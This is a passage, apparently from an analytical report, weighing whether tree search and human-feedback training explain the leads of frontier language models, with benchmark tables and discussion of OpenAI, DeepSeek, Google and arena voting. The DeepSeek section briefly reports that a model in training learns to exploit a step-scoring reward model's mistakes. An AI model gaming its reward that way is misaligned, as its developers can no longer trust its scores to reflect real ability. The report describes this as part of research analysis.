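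Zhang and colleagues compared this with standard MCTS on five mathematics benchmarks. Using the new count in both training and answering raised the average score by 4.96 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 4.37 for Qwen3-4B, which have about 7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparison looks fair because the new count adds almost no computation. The method also beat standard MCTS on seven information-search benchmarks, one of the few results that extend beyond mathematics. These gains suggest that ordinary MCTS wastes much of its computation when applied to text, as we would expect from Jang's argument. But they compare one tree search with another, so they don't show how much a developer gains by using tree search at all.

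### Does search help while a model is answering?

The survey by Wei and colleagues reports that methods based on MCTS routinely improve on greedy decoding by 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. In greedy decoding, the model writes one answer, taking the most likely token each time. A typical search in mathematics runs 16 to 128 trials per problem, according to the same survey, so it uses much more computing power than greedy decoding.

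Wei and colleagues propose a simple way of keeping account of this. The cost of answering one question is approximately

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

where $P_{\text{policy}}$ and $P_{\text{eval}}$ are the numbers of parameters in the model that writes and the model that evaluates, $T_{\text{policy}}$ and $T_{\text{eval}}$ are the numbers of tokens they process, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the cost of checking answers. If a model with 7 billion parameters writes one answer of 500 tokens, that takes about 7 trillion operations. If a search has it write 16,000 tokens and an equally large model evaluates all of them, the total is about 450 trillion, or 64 times as much. A gain of 20% could then come from the search or simply from the extra attempts.

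A fairer comparison is best-of-$n$, in which the model writes $n$ complete answers independently and a reward model or value network picks one. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes MCTS as slower than best-of-$n$ but more accurate. Ugadiarov and colleagues, who developed a modified search called ReSCALE, found that the accuracy advantage depends on the task and on how long the search runs. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and tested it on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and on Game24, a puzzle in which the player makes 24 from four numbers.

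| Method | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, Game24 | Accuracy, Game24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32 answers | 3,500 | 53.4% | 2,500 | 54.1% |
| AlphaZero-style search, small | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 200–2,000 | 74.4% |
| AlphaZero-style search, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% |
| AlphaZero-style search, large | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE, small | 500–2,000 | 55.1% | 200–2,000 | 71.6% |
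| ReSCALE, medium | 6,000–8,000 | 57.9% | 2,000–4,000 | 83.4% |
| ReSCALE, large | 16,000–18,000 | 58.4% | 4,000–6,000 | 85.3% |

On Game24, the medium search beat best-of-32 by 30 points with a similar number of tokens. This is strong evidence that search can help where a puzzle has few sensible steps and one bad step can ruin everything after it. On GSM8K, the small search beat best-of-32 by only 2.6 points, though it used fewer tokens. With the largest budget, the AlphaZero-style search used about five times as many tokens as best-of-32 and was barely more accurate.

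Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees behind the wrong answers and found that too many trials had gone to a few steps. ReSCALE corrects this mainly by allocating the first step's trials in rounds. With 8 candidates and 24 trials, for example, each candidate gets one trial, the best four then get two more each, and the best two of those get another four each. Accuracy then kept rising with the search budget, without any change to the model. Even so, the best average on GSM8K was 58.4%, far below GPT-4's 92%. Both GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so choosing a stronger model mattered far more here than adding search to a weak one.

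In a newer experiment, tree search beat independent sampling by about one percentage point when both made the same number of attempts. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested its own form of tree search on 902 mathematics problems. Both methods chose their final answer by majority vote. With 8 attempts per problem, search scored 66.5% and independent sampling scored 65.5%. With 128 attempts, they scored 67.9% and 66.9%.

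Search is also hard to run efficiently on modern chips, which are fast because they do many calculations at once. Each trial in MCTS depends on the results of the trials before it. Oren and colleagues explain that running several searches side by side doesn't solve this, because they start from the same position with the same networks and grow nearly the same tree. Independent answers can be generated at the same time, so two methods that use the same number of tokens may differ a good deal in how long the user waits.

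### Does search help in training?

AlphaZero benefited most from training on its own searches, and several groups have tried the same with language models. In their survey, Wei and colleagues name rStar-Math as an example of the most direct approach, which alternates between searching for good solutions and training the model on them. They warn that results in this field are hard to compare because papers use models of different sizes and count the computation for evaluation and checking differently.

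The natural baseline for tree search is ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no tree. Zhang and colleagues, who were trying to improve tree search, describe its gains over this training as modest. They cite DeepSeek's difficulties with MCTS and a finding that TreePO, another tree-based method, performs about as well as training without a tree.

In *DeepSearch*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) ran one of the clearest comparisons. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been through 3,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning and averaged 61.70% across six mathematics benchmarks. Searching on every problem would have taken too much computation, so they kept only the problems that the model solved less than a quarter of the time. For each of these, the program built a tree, checked the finished solutions and trained the model on the paths. If every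 solution was wrong, it trained the model against the one the model had been most confident in.

After 50 steps of this training, which took 330 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour), the model scored 62.95% without any search at test time. Wu and colleagues also gave the starting model 326 GPU hours of ordinary training, and it reached 61.78%. With nearly equal compute, training with the tree scored about 1.2 points higher.

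Wu and colleagues' larger efficiency claims deserve some caution. They say DeepSearch used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than longer ordinary training, but that figure compares it with a 1,883-hour run that scored 62.02%. Another ordinary run reached 62.08% after 789 hours, and DeepSearch used about 2.4 times fewer hours than that run, which had the best ordinary result. They also report a 72-fold improvement over the 24,000 GPU hours it took to train the starting model, but DeepSearch needed those hours too because it started from that model.

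The gain also depended on changing the algorithm. When Wu and colleagues added a basic form of MCTS to the training, the score fell to 60.27%, below the model's starting score. They reached 62.95% only after adding a new backup rule, separate credit for individual steps and other changes. One of these compared all the unexpanded leaves of the tree at once, instead of working down from the root as usual. Wu and colleagues measured each change on the same six benchmarks as the final result, so part of the last percentage point may come from picking the variant that happened to do best on them. They did not test larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

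Lu and colleagues tested their method, OPTS-TTPO, more broadly in September 2026. It is a tree search, but it doesn't use the PUCT rule. It takes an answer the model has written, estimates where a new attempt would improve it most, and has the model write new endings from there. Adding all these endings to the training data would distort it, because the same beginning would appear with many endings, so the method weights each branch. If an answer has three endings, each counts for a third.

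They trained four models, with 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, for 400 steps each and compared the method with PPO and DAPO, two standard methods that don't use a tree. Each method could use 4,096 attempts per step. The table shows average accuracy over 902 mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem and again no search at test time.

| Model | PPO | DAPO | OPTS-TTPO | Gain over the better of PPO and DAPO |
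|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 50.1% | 49.5% | 50.9% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9% | 59.1% | 61.2% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.1% | 60.5% | 64.4% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 68.8% | −0.1 points |

The comparison is fair. If anything, it favours the methods without a tree, since an attempt that starts in the middle of an answer should need fewer tokens than a complete one. Lu and colleagues also tested the method outside mathematics, although not with language models. On five simulated robot tasks, its final results were 18.7% better than PPO's on average. On 57 Atari games, it beat PPO on 34, lost on 22 and tied on one.

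None of these experiments used a language model with more than 8 billion parameters, and it is hard to guess what would happen in a much larger one. Four models are too few to show a trend, and their results are mixed. The advantage over DAPO disappeared on Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in the table, which might suggest that better models have less to gain. Compared with PPO alone, the gain grew with size among the base models, from 0.7 to 1.3 points, but shrank among the models that had already been post-trained, from 2.3 to 1.0.

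## Do the leading models use tree search?

Tree search has brought small language models only modest gains over simpler methods. A leading developer may have found a better way to use it, but developers publish little about how they train their best models. The available evidence comes in three grades: developers' disclosures about their own methods, outsiders' inferences from a model's answers, price or test scores, and rumours from anonymous sources.

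### Google's plans and the Q\* reports

In 2023, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Wired that people could think of Gemini, a language model then in development, as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* took these strengths to include reinforcement learning and tree search. In its launch post that December, *Introducing Gemini*, Google stressed that it had built the model from the start to work with text, code, audio, images and video. Gemini was still months from completion when Hassabis spoke, so his remark shows that DeepMind wanted to bring AlphaGo's methods to language but doesn't establish that the finished model used them.

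The November 2023 reports about OpenAI's Q\* are weaker evidence. Citing two unnamed people, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to OpenAI's board about a powerful discovery before the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Decoder pointed out that Reuters had not seen the letter, and that a source of The Verge denied that the board ever received it. Hetzner (2023) repeated the story in Fortune but relied on the same two people, so the Fortune article added no independent support.

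According to the reports, Q\* could solve grade-school mathematics problems that were not in its training data. This is only a rumour, and many methods could produce that result. Commentators guessed that Q\* used search largely because its name reminded them of Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and A\*, which finds the shortest route through a network. Neither of these algorithms is MCTS.

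### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. OpenAI wrote that o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working. Three contributors to the model gave a similar account in October, in a talk also titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024).

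OpenAI disclosed here that it used reinforcement learning, and the announcement does not mention tree search. But the announcement leaves out most of what an engineer would need to know. The following week, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that OpenAI had published little explicit information about the training. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. The behaviour OpenAI described is compatible with more than one method, because a model that had learned by imitating the results of a tree search might also back out of dead ends.

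### Two readings by the same researcher

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, at first concluded that o1 used search. In his Interconnects post *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, he guessed that OpenAI had trained it with a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. He suggested that o1 answered questions by generating several candidates for the next step, rating them and continuing from the best. He also suspected that Q\* had been an early method for finding good chains of reasoning with some kind of tree search.

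Lambert drew on several clues. OpenAI had published a graph in which accuracy rose with the computing power spent on each answer, which suggested that it could adjust a setting such as the number of candidates per step. The few chains of thought it released wandered and doubled back, whereas earlier language models tended to stick to a mistake once they had made it. o1-preview cost $60 per million output tokens, although Lambert doubted that it was any larger than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. He thought the price might cover steps that the model wrote and then discarded. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert suspected that this description was incomplete.

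In December he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. He described o1 as one long chain of thought, trained by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI could have drawn its graph without any dial, simply by giving the model each problem many times, sorting the answers by length and working out how often the answers in each group were correct. If 5,000-token answers were correct 50% of the time and 20,000-token answers 70% of the time, accuracy would rise with computing power even though every answer was a single stream of text.

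Lambert also offered an explanation for the doubling back. When he and his colleagues ran reinforcement learning for unusually long on their own model, Tulu 3, it began writing phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one answer. They had rewarded only outcomes, so a model can learn this habit without tree search or a score for every step. Lambert didn't return to the price, but a high price is weak evidence of tree search, since OpenAI had no direct competitor for o1 and could charge what customers would pay.

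When asked whether OpenAI used MCTS during training, Lambert now simply answered "No". He thought it would be very tricky to get a language model to produce one reasoning step at a time, branch reliably and have each branch checked. He attributed part of the confusion to the word "search", which researchers sometimes also use for the trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning, even though that process builds no tree.

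His December reading is more convincing because it assumes fewer hidden components and matches what OpenAI said, but it is still an inference. A reader of the post pointed out that it doesn't rule out search during training. OpenAI could have used search then, picked the best of several answers, and written chains of thought that start with a bad answer and turn to the good one. A model trained on these would produce a single stream of text, but its skill would still come from search.

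Some academics continued to favour search. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, treated search as one of the main components, but a roadmap doesn't show how OpenAI built o1. Even Lambert's September reading does not describe MCTS. He later summarised it as search of depth one, meaning that the model compares candidates for the next step and moves on, without returning to earlier branches, counting visits or passing results back up a tree. On either of his readings, customers were not using MCTS.

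### DeepSeek tried MCTS and gave it up

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has disclosed more about MCTS than OpenAI has. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers tried the method early in the development of R1, their reasoning model. They prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the program could treat each step as a move. A value model they had already trained guided the search towards answers. They then trained the language model and the value model on the resulting questions and answers and repeated the cycle, much as in AlphaZero's training.

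The researchers had trouble scaling up the cycle. The tree of possible texts is so large that they limited how far the search could extend each point in it. With that limit, the model could get stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than its close variants but worse than others that the search never reaches.

The value model was the other obstacle. It guides every step, so its errors compound. If a solution takes 20 steps and the value model picks a sound step 95% of the time, the chance of 20 sound choices in a row without backtracking is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. AlphaGo's value network became more accurate during training, and the search improved with it. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could evaluate small steps of text, so it could not get the same steady improvement.

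DeepSeek also reported trouble with process reward models, the step-by-step scorers that Lambert had first suspected o1 of using. Its researchers had the familiar difficulty of dividing reasoning into steps and judging each one. They also found that a model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and that retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates training.

These scorers were good at choosing among several finished answers, but DeepSeek judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation they required during large-scale reinforcement learning.

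The researchers wrote that MCTS can improve a model's answers when it has a value model trained in advance, but they could not make the model keep improving by training it on its own searches. R1 scored about the same as o1 on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students (79.8% against 79.2%), and its training did not include MCTS. Tree search was therefore not necessary for reaching o1's level on that test, whether or not OpenAI used it.

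### Why one failure doesn't settle the matter

DeepSeek warned that its failures with MCTS and process reward models do not rule out using them to build good reasoning models. It described one version of MCTS, tried early in the project, and gave no scores for it. Other developers may have better value models, more computing power or a different way of dividing text into steps.

DeepSeek's experience with plain reinforcement learning is a good reason to take the warning seriously. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer but became repetitive. The same method produced large gains on models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. If DeepSeek had stopped after the small models, it might have listed reinforcement learning among its failures as well.

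A search method can also fail because of a fixable detail. Ugadiarov and colleagues' AlphaZero-style search lost accuracy on school mathematics at its largest budget until they changed how it allocated trials.

The public record probably also overrepresents failures. A developer has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a method that works, but reveals little of value to competitors by reporting one it has abandoned. We would therefore expect to read about failed attempts at MCTS even if another company had succeeded.

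### Several answers at once

Developers openly use simpler methods than tree search, such as majority voting and best-of-$n$ selection, to apply extra computing power to a question. OpenAI and DeepSeek both published results on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | One answer | Several answers | How the program chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | Vote among 64 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | Vote among 64 |
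| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | Vote among 64 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 93% | Best of 1,000, by a learned scoring function |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 86.7% | Vote |

Voting added 4 to 12 points, far less than the 65-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o when each gives a single answer. Most of o1's advantage therefore came from the trained model itself rather than from voting among its answers.

A vote works when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and gives no wrong answer more than 10% of the time, then 64 attempts should produce about 26 votes for the right answer and no more than about 6 for any other. If it gets the problem right only 10% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 30% of the time, the wrong answer will usually win by about 19 votes to 6. A good scoring function can still pick one of the six correct answers. This may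 be why o1 did so much better when a scoring function chose among 1,000 answers than when 64 answers were put to a vote, although the scoring function also had nearly 16 times as many answers to choose from.

OpenAI showed how much the choice among candidate programs matters at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming. For each of six problems, the system wrote many candidate programs and submitted 50, which it chose using the contest's public tests, tests the model had written and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, whereas 50 programs chosen at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, without choosing among its programs. The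 official judging identified the correct programs instead, and it does this far more reliably than the system's own methods.

None of this is MCTS, because no attempt uses what the others found.

Google's Deep Think is harder to classify. Google released it in the Gemini app on 1 August 2025 for subscribers paying $250 a month, according to Willison's *Deep Think in the Gemini app*. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* described "parallel thinking", in which Gemini generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. OODA Loop's *Google rolls out Gemini Deep Think AI* called Deep Think Google's first publicly available multi-agent model, meaning one in which several instances of a model work on the same task. Revising and combining ideas goes beyond independent sampling, because later ideas can draw on earlier ones. But it doesn't require value estimates for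 unfinished branches or a rule for dividing trials among them, and we can't tell from Google's description whether Deep Think has either.

The mode seems to help a lot on some tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* reports that the February 2026 version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 31.1%. On MMMU-Pro, which combines text with images, they scored 81.5% and 81.0%. The two use different versions of Gemini, so an unknown part of the difference may come from a better underlying model.

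OpenAI sells Pro modes that use more computing power on each question. Its o1 announcement shows that it used voting and selection in tests, but not which methods the Pro modes use. *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses o1 Pro's architecture and search at answering time, but its analysis is inference by outsiders.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

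The clearest case of AlphaZero-style search with a language model is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July. Together with a second system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes the method in full, but AlphaProof is a specialised system, not a general-purpose model.

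AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies every step. Suppose the task is to prove that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$. When AlphaProof enters the command for induction, Lean returns two goals, which are to show that the statement holds for $n=1$ and that if it holds for $n$, it also holds for $n+1$. If AlphaProof enters a command that doesn't apply, Lean reports an error. Once no goals remain, the proof is complete and correct.

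Lean removes several of the obstacles that DeepSeek met. Each command is a step, so nobody has to decide where each step of reasoning ends. The checker tells valid steps from invalid ones without a fallible reward model, so the program can't earn a reward with an argument that only looks convincing. The program can attempt as many proofs as its computing power allows and train on the successful ones, just as AlphaZero learned from games whose results followed from the rules.

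A language model still has to propose sensible commands, because the number of possible commands is unlimited. A valid step can also lead nowhere, so the program has to estimate which goals it can probably prove. Somebody also has to translate the problem into Lean before the search can start, which is impossible for most of what people ask a chatbot. Nature Asia (2025) reported that Hubert and colleagues noted limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

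A year after AlphaProof's silver, Google reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with a version of Gemini. According to Willison, Deep Think is a variation of that model. The two Olympiads had different problems, so the medals are not a controlled comparison of methods. Still, Google got its better result from Gemini rather than AlphaProof, even in mathematics, where formal search has the most to offer.

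### What may still be undisclosed

Developers could have used tree search to train a model without users noticing. They could use MCTS to find solutions for the model to learn from. They could also use it to label individual reasoning steps as good or bad, then train a reward model on the labels. Wei and colleagues report that researchers increasingly label steps this way to avoid paying people to do it. They also call search methods the core of modern reasoning when a model answers a question, but the examples in their guide for practitioners, such as rStar-Math and LLaMA-Berry, are research systems and not the leading commercial models.

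Most of the detailed evidence about general-purpose models dates from 2024 and early 2025, several model generations ago. It covers OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek but not Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026. A developer may have adopted tree search since early 2025 or used it all along.

MCTS can help explain a capability gap only if the leading developer uses it. These disclosures neither establish nor rule out its use in leading general-purpose models, and the inferences and rumours are too weak to settle the question. Secret use would weaken the argument that a lead based on tree search must be short. If Anthropic or OpenAI had made MCTS work where DeepSeek could not, its advantage would lie in unpublished details that rivals would still have to discover.

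## How much capability does human feedback add?

Outsiders can only guess whether the leading developers use tree search, but OpenAI published its method for reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022 and wrote a year later that it had trained GPT-4 with it. The method seems to add very little capability when measured by exam questions, but it can add a great deal when measured by which of two answers people prefer.

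### From demonstrations to a reward

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a pretrained text predictor, into a family of assistants called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the models in three stages:

1. Demonstrations: the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
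2. Reward model: for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked several answers that models had written. The reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. Optimisation: the model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning with PPO made high-scoring answers more likely.

No person judges the answers in the third stage, so the contractors' preferences reach the model only through the reward model. To train the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs. A contractor who ranks nine answers has made 36 pairwise choices. The reward model gives each answer a number $r$, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two of these numbers into a probability:

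$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the same one that the ECI uses to turn capability into a benchmark score. If $r_w$ is the reward for the answer the contractor preferred and $r_l$ the reward for the other, the loss for that pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 2 and the second a 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, it predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$ if the contractor preferred the first answer, but $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$ if they preferred the second, in which case training pushes the scores harder in the other direction. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same results, because only the difference between the scores matters.

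The labels are noisy. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose labels were not in their training data, which is nearly as good as asking another contractor.

### The penalty for drifting

To keep the model from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model that came out of the first stage:

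$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to that answer. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many prompts and answers.

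If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 10 = 0.23$. An answer with a reward of 2 then counts as only 1.77. Training can still change the model a lot, but only where the gain in reward outweighs the penalty.

### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3. Its win rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so GPT-3 must already have had some of the ability that made InstructGPT look better.

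Training on comparisons improved the model beyond what demonstrations alone had achieved. The largest InstructGPT model won 73% of the time against a model of the same size that had been through only the first stage. Both stages also took little computation. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more to make models helpful to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in size.

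That conclusion applies to the requests the customers sent. More than half of these asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were the kinds of questions or classification tasks found in academic benchmarks. RLHF made the model worse on several such benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing pretraining text into the third stage reversed much of the decline, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

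### Almost the same exam scores

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice questions from a large set of exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by far more than 0.3 points. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI trained both with human feedback, so the use of RLHF can't explain that difference, although OpenAI may have applied it better to GPT-4.

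Post-training also significantly reduced GPT-4's calibration on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, and the pretrained GPT-4 was close to this ideal.

RLHF did help on TruthfulQA, a factual test whose questions have a popular misconception as the tempting answer, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. The pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. Multiple-choice exams may also understate what feedback adds, because the listed options already show the model what kind of answer to give, and someone who types a question into a chatbot doesn't provide them.

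### Eliciting an ability and creating one

The two results fit together if RLHF mostly changes which of a model's abilities a user can draw on. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question isn't always an answer. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked what a list in a piece of code was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT explained the list. Ouyang and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate the contrast, but they noted that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time, which suggests that it had the ability but used it unreliably.

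The penalised objective shows why we should expect this. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the policy that maximises it exactly:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. A separate factor, $Z(x)$, only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

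Suppose a model asked about a piece of code explains it half the time and does something useless the other half. If the explanation earns 1 more point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of an explanation by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The user sees a much better assistant, although the model could already give every one of its answers before training. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward.

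Tilting may also explain the loss of calibration, because it can make a model more confident without adding any information about the question. If a model gives one option 70% and the other 30%, and the reward favours the first by the same amount, tilting raises the first option's probability to 95%.

The line between eliciting a capability and creating one isn't sharp. If the starting model would write a certain proof once in a million attempts, the same tilt raises that to only 7 in a million. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to 2%. For a user, that is close to a new ability. But the formula describes the ideal end point of training. In practice, the model must first produce the proof by chance, and the reward model has to score it highly. Ordinary preference data helps little with that. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in December 2024 that standard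 RLHF mainly controls style and improves only a few capabilities slightly. He noted that 80% of the preference data for Meta's Llama 3.1 was general chat.

### Can feedback explain a lead in users' votes?

A defender of the claim can reply that an ability matters little if nobody can use it. People compare the models available to them, and if two developers have equally good pretrained models, the one with better feedback training will have the better product. Lambert himself leaned this way around the start of 2024. In Interconnects' *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s*, he repeated hearsay that GPT-4 had not been very useful before its alignment tuning, and he expected open models to match its benchmark scores well before they matched its usefulness. If he was right, RLHF could explain a gap in rankings based on people's votes even if it explained no gap in exam scores.

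A recent experiment lets us compare rankings by benchmark and by human vote on models with the same pretraining. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten frontier models each post-train a small open model from NVIDIA, with about 30 billion parameters. Each worked for up to six days and chose its own data and methods. Huang and colleagues then ran the ten finished models on 20 benchmarks and had people vote between pairs of anonymous answers.

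The two rankings partly agreed. The rank correlation between progress on capability benchmarks and people's ratings was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Scores in competition mathematics had no clear relation to the ratings. The version trained by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on the 2026 AIME, the best of the ten, but came eighth in the ratings. It had learned to reason at length, and its hidden reasoning sometimes used up the arena's limit of 2,048 tokens before it reached an answer. People also preferred longer answers, which won 72% of the decisive votes when the two answers differed in length.

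All ten models first learned from examples of good answers, and six then had a further round of training on preferences. Their median ratings, which Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, were far apart, while their median benchmark results were nearly equal:

| Final training step | Models | Median benchmark progress | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 4 | 43% | 936 |
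| Preference training | 6 | 44.5% | 1,024.5 |

Benchmark progress is the share of the gap between the untrained model and NVIDIA's own post-trained version that a model closes. The rating difference of about 88 points means a typical model from the second group would win about 62% of votes against a typical one from the first. We would expect this if preference training helped with votes and did little for benchmarks. But the training agents chose their own methods, so the better agents may simply have been more likely to add preference training.

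In a second round, each agent received the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models came closer to NVIDIA's version in people's ratings, and the median gain was 28 points, enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The median benchmark gain was 2% of the distance to NVIDIA's version, and changes in votes were unrelated to changes in benchmark scores. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, 172 points, as its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Another model gained 98 points without writing more, so longer answers don't explain all of the gains. Every agent received votes, so there is no comparison group to show how much three more days of training would have helped without them.

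Presentation also affects votes in a much larger dataset. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous models. After controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even contest into about 54 to 46. Adjusting the ranking for formatting moved one version of Mistral Large from third to 24th among 116 models.

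The adjusted ranking may not measure real ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted one measured capability better. A long, well-organised answer may win because it is more complete, and adjusting for length removes some of that advantage along with the effect of superficial style.

Developers can also climb a ranking without improving their models much. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies tested many private variants on Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, and published only the best, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. If a company tests ten equally good variants and chance moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points above the true value on average.

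RLHF can therefore explain part of a lead in people's votes, since it trains a model on almost exactly what the votes measure. But a lead in votes doesn't prove that a model had better feedback training. People preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of prompts, although OpenAI had trained both with RLHF. RLHF also explains little of the gaps of weeks and months on the ECI, which leaves out rankings based on votes.

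### What preference training adds to newer models

Developers now usually train a model on several kinds of reward, including rewards for checkable answers, so it is hard to tell how much training on preferences contributes. In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took an open pretrained model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages of post-training, ending with RLHF, and published separate figures for each stage. The table shows some of the benchmarks that each stage was meant to improve.

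| Stage | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
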